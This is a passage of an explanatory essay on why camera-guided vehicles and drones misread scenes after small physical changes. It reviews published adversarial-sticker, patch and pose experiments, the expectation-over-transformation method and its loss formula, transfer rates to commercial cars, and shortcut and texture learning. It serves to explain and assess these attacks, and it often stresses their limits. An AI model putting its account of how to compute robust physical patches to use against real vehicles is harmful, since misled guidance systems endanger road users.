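# Why machines that recognise patterns without understanding the scene can fail after small physical changes

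## How a camera-guided machine turns a scene into movement

Many modern cars and drones, and some weapons, steer by cameras and neural networks. Small changes to a real scene, such as a sticker or a patch of paint, can make these machines misread things that a person reads correctly. In the best-known case, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). Any driver would still have read it as a stop sign, but a neural network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph from the lab tests and in 84.8 percent of the video frames recorded by phone from a moving car.

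The network was not controlling that car. A wrong label must pass through several more steps before it can make a car run a stop sign, and each step can enlarge, reduce or remove the error.

### From sensors to steering

The traditional design is a chain of separate programs that starts with data from sensors. A camera takes many pictures a second, and some vehicles add radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, Chi, Msahli and colleagues contrast Tesla's Autopilot, which relies mainly on cameras, with Waymo's robotaxis, which combine cameras and lidar. Engineers still disagree about which approach is better. Waymo defends its own in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), saying that cameras "aren't enough".

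Next, a detection program finds the objects in each picture and labels them, for example as a stop sign or a cyclist. Tracking links these detections over time, so that a sign the detector finds in one frame, misses in the next and finds again in the third is still treated as one sign in one place. Prediction estimates where moving objects will be in a few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, such as a smooth halt at the stop line, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The steps that turn sensor data into statements about the surroundings make up the perception system. The whole chain, from sensor to wheel or rotor, is the guidance system.

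Engineers like the chain because each part has a clear job and they can usually find the part that failed. Its weakness is that each part can use only what the previous part passes to it. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives the example of a ball on the road. On a highway, hitting the ball may be less dangerous than braking hard in front of other traffic, but the planner can't apply that rule unless the perception system has been designed to detect balls.

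The alternative is end-to-end driving, in which engineers train a single system on the final task, from sensor data to a path or steering commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach from ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering, to PilotNet, which learned from recordings of human drivers and then controlled a car on real roads. The right steering at a junction depends on the route as well as the view, so later systems also take a route command. Because recordings of good driving contain few examples of a car that has drifted out of position, a small error by a system trained on them can lead to situations where another error is more likely.

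Many influential end-to-end systems keep an internal map of the scene or a list of objects, according to Guan and colleagues, and count as end-to-end because developers train these parts together for the sake of the final plan. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) calls such designs modular end-to-end, as opposed to monolithic ones, which go from sensor data to planning or control with no intermediate tasks. The newest branch, vision-language-action models, handles text as well as images and movements. Wayve, a London startup that offers carmakers a learned driving system, has raised $2.8 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). The design affects how people can study failures, because a chain of separate steps has labels to inspect, whereas in a monolithic network the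 first visible sign of a misreading may be the path itself.

### What the network computes

A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel. A neural network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results go to the next layer, which repeats the process with its own weights. The last layer outputs a handful of numbers. Nothing in the arithmetic refers to roads or stopping, and the same network might sort road signs or handwritten digits depending on its weights.

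Training sets the weights. In supervised learning, the usual method, people supply images with the correct labels. The network produces an answer for each image, and a formula called the loss converts that answer into a penalty. A common choice for labelling tasks is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. This penalty is about 0.1 if the probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the penalty, and the training program shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, the network labels most of the training images correctly. The procedure favours any arithmetic that achieves this, including arithmetic that relies on shortcuts, which are cues that happen to accompany the correct label in the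 training images but don't make it correct.

A classifier is a network that takes one image and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. A last step, the softmax function, makes the scores look like probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit" become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The answer is the label with the highest value, and that value is the confidence score. The values add up to one whatever the picture shows. The classifier in the stop-sign result had only 17 labels, all common American road signs, so it would have labelled a photograph of a cat as one of those signs.

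A detector has to find objects as well as name them. From a picture of a whole street, it returns any number of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Evaluators often accept a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. An object that the detector misses gets no box and therefore no confidence score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that ordinary detectors also give no probability that a region is unoccupied, which the planner could use to judge how likely the road ahead is to be clear.

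A score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of being right only if the network is calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains this with an example in which 80 of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct. In the paper's tests, an old five-layer network was close to calibrated. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The paper suggests this happens because, once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to one.

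Guo and colleagues also found that a single correction factor, fitted on a separate set of images, removes much of the excess confidence. The correction relies on later images resembling the ones used to fit it. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a detector's calibration often fails in new conditions, and its scores can be too high or too low. At best, a confidence score therefore describes how often the network is right across many similar pictures. It does not measure how closely the current picture resembles the training data, and the success rate no longer applies when an attacker chooses the picture. In lab photographs of the stickered stop sign, the score for "Speed Limit 45" ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. At 0.37, "Stop" was just behind at 0.31, which a cautious planner might have treated as a warning. The 0.79 score would have given little sign of a problem, and when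 the same researchers attacked another classifier, the wrong label scored as high as 0.99.

### Counting attacks, and what they do to a car

An attacker can mislead a network by reversing the training procedure, holding the weights fixed and changing the image until the loss rises. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model gets it wrong while people still read it correctly. Doing this directly requires the weights. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or none, though a black-box attacker may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. The stop-sign experiment was white-box, but manufacturers keep the networks in commercial cars secret, so an attacker in the street normally has only black-box access.

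An attacker who cannot inspect a model can compute an adversarial example on an open model and try it on the closed one, a method called transfer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that this can work. They altered images of handwritten digits to defeat six small models, one at a time. Each set of images defeated its own model every time and the other five at rates between 2 and 87 percent, so transfer can't be assumed. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on the sign readers of four car models from best-selling brands in the United States. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, source model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. But an attack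 succeeded every time against particular functions of particular cars.

Figures like these are attack success rates, and they depend on what the researchers count. Eykholt and colleagues used a strict rule:

attack success rate = (images that the network labels correctly when clean and as the attacker's target when altered) ÷ (images that the network labels correctly when clean)

An untargeted version of the rule accepts any wrong label, not only the one the attacker chose. Both versions exclude pictures that the network would have misread without the stickers.

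Other studies measure an attack's success differently, and the difference can be large. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4 and ran the video through several detectors. Their most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2 percent, which is the detector's miss rate averaged over nine distance bands. Averaging the paper's measurements for the clean sign in the same way gives a miss rate of about 66 percent, because this detector found no clean stop sign beyond 20 metres. Altering the sign therefore raised the miss rate by about five percentage points.

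The study's main purpose was to distinguish errors in labelling from errors in movement. The researchers fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and controllers, and had it approach the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The car did not overrun the stop line under any of the five attacks. At 30 mph it needed about 15 metres to brake, and under one of the attacks that did well on average, the detector still found the sign 90.4 percent of the time between 15 and 20 metres. The tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake, so later missed detections did not prevent it from stopping in time.

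When the same researchers redesigned the attack to target the whole car, the share of runs with a violation rose by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks had failed because they targeted only the detector, so their failure offers little reassurance. A system-level failure is a wrong movement or decision by the whole machine, and we can't tell from the rate of wrong labels, high or low, how often one will follow.

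### From altered files to altered roads

According to NIST, attacks on learned classifiers go back at least to 2004, when they targeted spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in 2013, in work that dealt only with digital files. Their changes were too faint for people to notice and fooled the network every time, while random noise heavy enough to make digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a quick way to compute such changes. For *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered images and photographed them with a phone. At the strongest setting, the network misclassified about two thirds of the photographs, compared with a fifth for unaltered prints. In 2017, *Standard detectors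 aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* responded to that year's attacks using stickers on road signs, but by the end of the year Eykholt's group had extended its method to a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against a commercial sign reader, in a car on the road. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) catalogues later attacks that use clothing, solid objects, projected light and lasers. Some hide whole vehicles from detectors, and some work on lidar.

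A common explanation for all of these cases is that the machine does pattern recognition but lacks situational understanding. On this view, it assigns labels using statistical regularities in its training examples, but doesn't grasp what the things in a scene mean for one another and for the task, or what is likely to happen next. A human driver who sees a stop sign with stickers on it can also use the junction, the painted line and the crossing traffic to tell that they should stop.

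Lack of understanding is a plausible explanation for these failures, but the simulated car does not fit it well. The car stopped at the altered signs because its tracker had retained an earlier detection, even though neither the tracker nor the detector understands traffic. Something much simpler than understanding was enough to prevent the failure. It therefore remains unclear whether missing understanding causes these failures or only accompanies them, and whether better training data or a different architecture can supply what is missing.

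## What counts as a small physical change

Lack of understanding seems like a good explanation for these failures largely because the changes look so small. If a few stickers make a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, it seems unlikely that the network knew what a stop sign was. Researchers use "small" in three senses. A change is small in pixel values if no pixel's value changes much. It is small in area if most of the image stays exactly the same, even if the rest is completely replaced. It is small in meaning if a competent person still reads the scene the same way.

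Whether a change counts as small depends on how it is measured. Moving a whole picture by one pixel makes little difference to a viewer, but for most pictures it is a large change by the usual measures of pixel distance, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Stickers on a stop sign, by contrast, change some pixels drastically but leave most of the picture alone. Research commonly uses stickers that cover about 5 percent of the image, according to *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024).

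For the argument about understanding, a change counts as small if it barely alters what the scene means, even if people can see it. Attackers rarely need the change to be invisible either. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only if nobody could tell the altered input from the original, and found no convincing example.

| Change | Pixel values | Area | Meaning for a person |
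|---|---|---|---|
| Faint computed noise | Small | Whole image | Same |
| Computed stickers or patch | Large | Small | Same, though the sticker may look odd |
| Wear, dirt, ordinary graffiti | Varies | Usually small | Same, unless it hides the sign |
| Familiar object in an odd pose | Large | As large as the object | Same object, often a different situation |
| Readable text or an added object | Large | Usually small | Depends on the text or object |

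Dirt, scratches and rust are not designed to fool a network, but they can still cause a misreading by chance. Networks also misread clean signs. The classifier in the stop-sign experiment was 91 percent accurate on its test images, so it misread about one ordinary sign in eleven. An error on a dirty sign is therefore weak evidence that the dirt caused it, unless the same network reads the clean sign correctly.

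It is harder to decide whether an odd pose counts as a small change. An overturned school bus is still a school bus, so a classifier that calls it something else is wrong. But to a driver, a bus on its side means a crash, so the change in meaning is large. Gilmer and colleagues also note that knocking over a stop sign is much easier than computing stickers to fool a sign reader, and works every time. A human driver might miss the fallen sign too, so this failure is weak evidence of a problem specific to machines.

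The same paper mentions pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. A detector that finds a speed limit sign on someone's shirt has recognised the pattern correctly, but the guidance system makes an error if it then treats the sign as an instruction to traffic. Of the cases in the table, this one best fits the explanation that machines fail because they don't understand the scene. Written words placed in a scene can similarly confuse models that process language.

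### How tiny changes add up

The simplest possible classifier computes a linear score, which is a single weighted sum of its inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used this case to show how changes too faint to see can have a large effect. An attacker who knows the weights raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way. The total is

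change in score = size of each step × average size of a weight × number of inputs

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose that each input runs from 0 to 1, that the weights have an average size of 0.01, and that the attacker moves every input by 2/255, which is two brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The score then moves by 2/255 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 11.8. If this is the raw score for one label and the other scores don't change, the softmax function increases the ratio of that label's probability to any other label's more than 100,000-fold.

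The direction of each step matters as much as the number of inputs. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and with weights of equal size the score would typically move by about 0.03. This is why heavy random noise can do less damage than a faint computed pattern. The attacker can also move the score less when an image has fewer inputs. On a greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the same worst-case step would move it by only 0.06.

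Now suppose the attacker can change only 1 percent of the inputs, but can change them a lot. A patch that moves 1,505 inputs by 0.5 on average, each in the worst direction, shifts the score by 1,505 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 7.5. That is nearly two thirds of the effect of the faint noise. If the weights are of similar size everywhere, the shift in a linear score depends on the total amount of change and not on how the attacker distributes it, even though the two images would look very different to a person.

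Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. They lightened or darkened every pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range, choosing whichever direction increased the model's error more. The digits were still readable, but the model's error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

The sum above is exact for a linear score, but a deep network is only linear in pieces, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lay on different linear pieces, contrary to what Goodfellow's explanation assumes. It also found that the network switched pieces more often along the attack direction than along random ones. The sum therefore shows how small changes can accumulate, but it can't predict how far a real network's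 score will move. Other explanations of the same weakness rely on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

The example also assumes that the attacker knows every weight, that each pixel's value can change in the required direction, and that every altered number reaches the network intact. Outdoors, the third assumption fails first. A difference of two brightness steps can easily disappear in the printer or the camera, and if the picture shifts by a single pixel, each change is multiplied by the weight for a neighbouring pixel.

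### What a printed pattern has to survive

A digital attack changes the numbers in an image after the camera has taken it. Wei and colleagues explain that a physical attack changes the object beforehand, so the pattern must still work when photographed from an unknown distance and angle in unknown light. Distance blurs fine detail. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) studies printed patterns intended to hide vehicles from networks that analyse images taken from overhead. In that study, each camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so about seven of the pattern's dots side by side merged into one pixel. A slanted view squashes the pattern, sunlight and shade shift its colours, and a printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show.

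Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the variation in the calculation. Their method, called expectation over transformation, looks for one altered object that works on average across many simulated views. In terms of the loss, it chooses the altered version x′ that minimises

average over t of [ −log P(wrong label | t(x′)) + λ × distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

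Here x is the original, and t is one way the object might appear to the camera, for instance turned by 20 degrees in dim light. P is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label. The first term is the ordinary training loss with that label in place of the correct one. The second term penalises visible change, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Averaging the loss over views changes which pattern the method chooses. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from the front but 0.01 from the side. Its average loss over the two views, leaving out the second term, is about 2.3. Another pattern gives the wrong label a probability of only 0.6 from either direction, but its average loss is lower, at about 0.5, so the method chooses it. An attacker who considered only the front view would choose the first pattern, which would stop working as the car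 turned.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle, a target picked at random, in 82 photographs, gave some other wrong label in 16, and was right in two. It labelled an altered baseball an espresso in 59 photographs out of 100. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The researchers note that making a pattern work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, which makes the pattern harder to keep inconspicuous.

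Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this requirement reduces an attack's success. When they fitted a separate printable pattern to each of 24 simulated aerial images, without requiring it to survive printing or a change of view, all 24 attacks succeeded. A single printable pattern designed for every vehicle and altitude succeeded on 41.7 percent of the same images. The fitted patterns also made the network miss parts of the vehicle well outside the area they covered, while the general pattern mostly affected only the area it covered. A striking picture of a successful attack may therefore show a pattern fitted to that one picture, which no attacker could use against a moving vehicle.

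### Three experiments from 2017 and 2018

Most of the networks in the best-known experiments on small physical changes are around a decade old. The details of these experiments still matter because later work copied their methods and people often cite their results without stating the conditions.

For the stop-sign experiment, Eykholt and colleagues trained one sign classifier on American signs and another on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, and computed separate stickers for each. In the laboratory test they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The attack's perfect score against the American classifier is based on those 15 photographs. For the drive-by test they started recording about 250 feet from the sign, approached at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame.

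The second classifier was more accurate on ordinary signs, at 95.7 percent, but hardly more resistant to the stickers. It classified the stickered stop sign as an 80 speed limit sign in 80 percent of the laboratory positions and 87.5 percent of the drive-by frames. Eykholt's group also printed a full-size stop sign with fainter changes spread across its whole face. The American classifier misclassified this version in every photograph and every frame, so changes can cover a large area and still cause errors outdoors while the sign continues to look like a stop sign.

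In all of these tests, a person cropped the sign out of each picture by hand before the classifier processed it. When the group used a partly random crop instead, the stickers produced the intended label less often, in 70 percent of cases for the American classifier and 60 percent for the other, but both still mislabelled the sign at least 90 percent of the time. In a car, a detector must first find the sign, and the experiment did not test that step.

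In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues computed a printed sticker that could be placed in almost any scene, not just on a sign, to make a classifier report a toaster. It was the first sticker to be called an adversarial patch. They used the same kind of averaging as Athalye's group, but varied the background picture as well as the view. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97 percent confidence. After they put the sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the scene as a toaster with 99 percent confidence.

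As a control, the researchers pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which worked much less well than a patch of the same size. Part of the problem is that a classifier has to give one label to a whole picture, even if the picture contains several things. Brown and colleagues suggest that training teaches it to pick the most prominent item. They expected a detector to report a toaster where the patch was, with no effect on what it reported elsewhere in the picture. They also tried the printed patch on a phone app whose network they had not used, and it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

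Changing an object's position or angle can make a classifier fail, even without a computed pattern. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) took 30 detailed computer models of things found in traffic, such as school buses and fire trucks, and rendered them in random poses against a plain background. A standard classifier labelled 83 percent of images correctly when the objects appeared in common views, slightly better than its result on real photographs. In random poses, its median accuracy across the objects was 3 percent.

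That figure is a poor guide to how often a car would meet the problem, because random sampling gives an upside-down bus the same weight as an upright one and includes objects far from the camera. The paper also reports that, starting from a pose the classifier got right, a tilt of about 8 degrees could be enough to cause an error. But the starting poses came from the same random sample, in which correct answers were rare, and many of them may already have been close to failing. A bus that starts in its usual upright position could be tilted further before the classifier fails.

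Alcorn and colleagues also found that 99.9 percent of the poses that fooled their classifier with high confidence fooled AlexNet, an older network, too. This is weak evidence that errors transfer between the networks, because AlexNet got 99.67 percent of random poses wrong anyway. Retraining AlexNet on odd poses was more informative. Its error rate fell to 6.7 percent for the objects it had trained on, but was still 89.2 percent for different objects with the same labels. Learning what particular buses look like upside down helped it very little with other buses.

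### Transfer to detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly targets detectors, and researchers now try to make patches that work on networks they have not seen. They usually report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there. The mean of this score over all labels, called mAP, is an imperfect measure of an attack, and *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) warns that it becomes less reliable when several detections overlap.

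In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) computed patches to hide people from one detector, then pasted them digitally into pictures for seven others. One patch cut average precision from 100 to 22 on the original detector and to 27 on a small detector from a related family. On the largest detector in that family, the score fell only to 78. A patch of random noise lowered it to 88, so the computed pattern accounted for only ten points of the drop.

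For the physical test, the researchers showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The patches generally had less effect as the camera moved away, but the results were erratic and also depended on lighting and pose. This test used the detector for which the researchers had computed the patches. They also tried the other detectors, but write that the results were "not good enough to be reported". Researchers seldom publish such failures, so published success rates probably make transfer between detectors look easier than it is.

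The most direct recent attempt to make a transferable patch for driving is *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers computed a single patch on two detectors together, hoping it would exploit weaknesses the two share with others. On a third detector, not used to make the patch, it reduced mean average precision (mAP) to 32 on a standard set of everyday photographs. Plain white, grey and random-noise patches left mAP between 52 and 57. This difference of at least 20 points shows that the attack transfers, at least for digital images. The paper also shows printed patches hiding vehicles outdoors and people indoors, but it describes the success rates only as high and gives no figures.

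Printed patches can fool a detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 types of patch in 540 phone images, taken from 3 to 9 metres away at various angles and in five levels of light. The patches worked across these conditions when the detector had no defence, but two of the defence programs in the study largely removed their effect. It remains uncertain how well printed patches work on a detector their makers have never had access to. This is the usual situation on a road, and patches tested on commercial cars in this situation have mostly failed.

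Shrestha and colleagues used stricter controls than most to study this question. In simulation, their pattern beat a control patch of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points on any of four detectors, so most of its apparent success came from having any object on the vehicle. Even on one of the networks they had used to compute the pattern, which labels every pixel of an image, the printable pattern succeeded in only 12.7 percent of cases, compared with 8.2 percent for a plain grey square.

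No transfer was detected when the patterns were printed and photographed. But the test was so small that its result was compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3 percent, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 percent. The printed patterns may therefore have worked as well as predicted or not at all, and a larger physical test would be needed to find out.

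## What a pattern recogniser learns from images

An attack computed on one network can work on another only if both respond to some of the same features in an image. The features a network responds to depend on its training, which doesn't take into account why a label is correct.

An image classifier learns statistical regularities in the form of a decision rule, a fixed calculation that turns any grid of pixel values into a label. Training selects a rule only by its loss. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and no other animal does. A rule that detects grass can then have the same loss as a rule that detects cows, and nothing in the training procedure favours the one that people wanted.

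Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put this into mathematical terms. Take a task with two labels, y = +1 for "dog" and y = −1 for "cat". A cue f is any calculation that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry the picture looks, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The cue is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

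so that high values tend to go with dogs and low values with cats. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change, δ, to every image:

average of [lowest value of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose one cue averages 0.9 and an attacker can shift it by at most 0.2. Its average after the attack is still at least 0.7. Another cue averages 0.5, but the attacker can shift it by 2, to −1.5, so that it indicates the wrong label. Ordinary training uses both cues because the loss on unaltered images depends only on their averages before the attack.

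### Shortcuts, overfitting and ignorance

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues give a toy example of a network learning the wrong cue. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the objects by their position instead of their appearance, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when position no longer matched the label.

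A rule of this sort is a shortcut. It works on the training images and on new images of the same kind, but fails on images that differ systematically from them. An overfitted rule works only on the training images and fails even on new images of the same kind. A network can also use a rule that doesn't distinguish the categories, such as labelling an image "star" whenever it contains a white pixel, although moons contain white pixels too.

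| Rule | Training images | New images of the same kind | Systematically different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitted | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended | Works | Works | Works |

Developers usually test a network on images set aside at random from the same collection as the training images. This exposes overfitting, but a network that relies on a shortcut still passes because the shortcut also works on the test images. We can infer from a high score that a sign classifier has done more than memorise its training photographs, but not which cues it uses.

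The same paper describes a real classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals. It had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, so identifying the hospital was enough for reasonably good predictions. The classifier performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

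The usual loss encourages networks to rely on the first cue that works. If grass alone brings the probability of "cow" to 0.99, the remaining loss is about 0.01, so learning the animal's shape as well can barely reduce it. The network's design also limits which cues it can learn. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so it could not have learned the star-and-moon shortcut.

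Animals take shortcuts too. Rats in one maze experiment seemed to distinguish colours they can barely see, but researchers found that they were smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a machine with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results. Failure without the shortcut also doesn't prove that the ability can't be learned. The rats failed without the smell because they had relied on it, but they might have learned to use something else if it had never been there.

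### Texture against shape

In the best-known experiment on which cues classifiers use, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which an object's shape and surface disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the standard design at the time, and ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The researchers made 1,280 of these cue-conflict pictures in 16 everyday categories, using only source images that all four networks in the test had classified correctly. Ten people saw each picture for less than a third of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The score ignores answers that match neither cue:

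shape bias = answers matching the shape ÷ (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

The test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, while the networks chose it between 17.2 and 42.9 percent of the time. ResNet-50, which later studies often use as their baseline, chose the shape 22.1 percent of the time. It classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

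The researchers suspected that the preference for texture came from the training photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. They then repainted all the photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Trained and tested on the repainted set, the patch-limited network scored only 10 percent. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same set reached a shape bias of 81 percent. Its architecture had not changed, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the data. The retrained ResNet-50 was also more robust to most kinds of noise and distortion, though not to blur.

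Later work has questioned whether "texture" is the right word for what the networks rely on. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the cue-conflict pictures had texture across the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture to use. The textures also contained fragments of shape, and the silhouettes on the icons may have made people more likely to choose by shape. The researchers instead removed one cue at a time, by smoothing away texture or by cutting the picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. They then measured how much of their original accuracy 20 people and 12 networks kept.

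ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when Burgert's group smoothed images to reduce their texture, but only 28 percent when the group cut them into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. People kept 98 percent after smoothing and 76 percent after shuffling. The group concludes that the network relied mainly on local shape. But by the paper's measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The network might have lost much more accuracy if all the texture had gone.

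*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines problems with the shape-bias score. A network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose any label, they named the shape in 4 percent of cue-conflict pictures on average and the texture in 21 percent, which corresponds to a shape bias of 16 percent. When the same networks chose from a restricted list for the same pictures, the averages were 20 and 30 percent, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40 percent. On cleaner images that show one cue at a time, a standard ResNet-50 was almost evenly balanced between texture and shape.

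Both sides' results suggest that the older networks depended more than people do on small local details, whether we call those details texture or parts of a shape. This may help explain why a small patch can outweigh the rest of a picture, although these experiments did not involve patches.

Relying on texture isn't always a fault. When Burgert's group trained ResNet-50 on overhead images, removing texture reduced its accuracy much more than it did for everyday photographs. From above, surface pattern often distinguishes a field from a housing estate.

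### An object pasted into the scene

*The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) showed that adding an object to an image can change what a detector reports elsewhere in it, whereas Brown and colleagues expected their toaster patch to affect a detector only where the patch was. Rosenfeld and colleagues cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places in a picture of a living room. The detector often missed the elephant, and in one position it reported a chair instead. Other objects, including a cup and a book, also changed labels or disappeared from the results, sometimes when the elephant was nowhere near them.

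To measure how common this was, the researchers took 29 images and moved a pasted object across each in steps of five pixels. At each position, they matched the detector's boxes for the original objects with its boxes from before the change and calculated their average overlap. The average fell below one half at 20.6 percent of positions, in many cases because the pasted object was covering something. At positions where it covered none of the original objects, the figure was 4.5 percent.

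That lower figure is the better measure of effects at a distance, but it includes only severe disruption. If one of four objects vanishes and the other three boxes stay exactly where they were, the average is 0.75, which is not low enough to count. Raising the threshold to 0.95 includes such cases and increases the share of affected positions to 9 percent.

A separate test shows that an object's surroundings can change its label. A detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. When the researchers blanked out everything outside the detector's box, it still reported a zebra. When they also blanked out everything inside the box except the cat, the label became "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog", although the cat's pixels stayed the same throughout.

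Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes. A detector's box is a rectangle, so it includes some background, and the calculation for each box also uses pixels outside it. Detectors delete boxes that overlap one with a higher confidence score, so hiding an object can restore a box that the program would otherwise have deleted, and this can cause further changes. The cut-out edges were also unlike anything in the training photographs, so failures might be less common with a real object in a real room.

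Using the surroundings to identify an object can be reasonable, and people also recognise objects faster in their usual settings. In one altered picture, the detector reported a cow's foot near a television as a remote control, which would be a sensible guess for a small dark shape in most living rooms. The detector had learned which things tend to appear together, and this misled it when the scene contained an unusual combination.

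### Learning from labels that look wrong

Besides visible cues such as grass, elephant skin and a nearby television, networks might use cues that people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and on a simplified version of ImageNet.

1. They trained a classifier on the ordinary photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a new label at random and altered the pixels very slightly until the classifier gave that label. A photograph of a dog might now come out as "cat".
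3. They saved the altered photograph with its new label. To a person, the result was a collection of normal pictures with mostly wrong labels.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on this collection alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their true labels.

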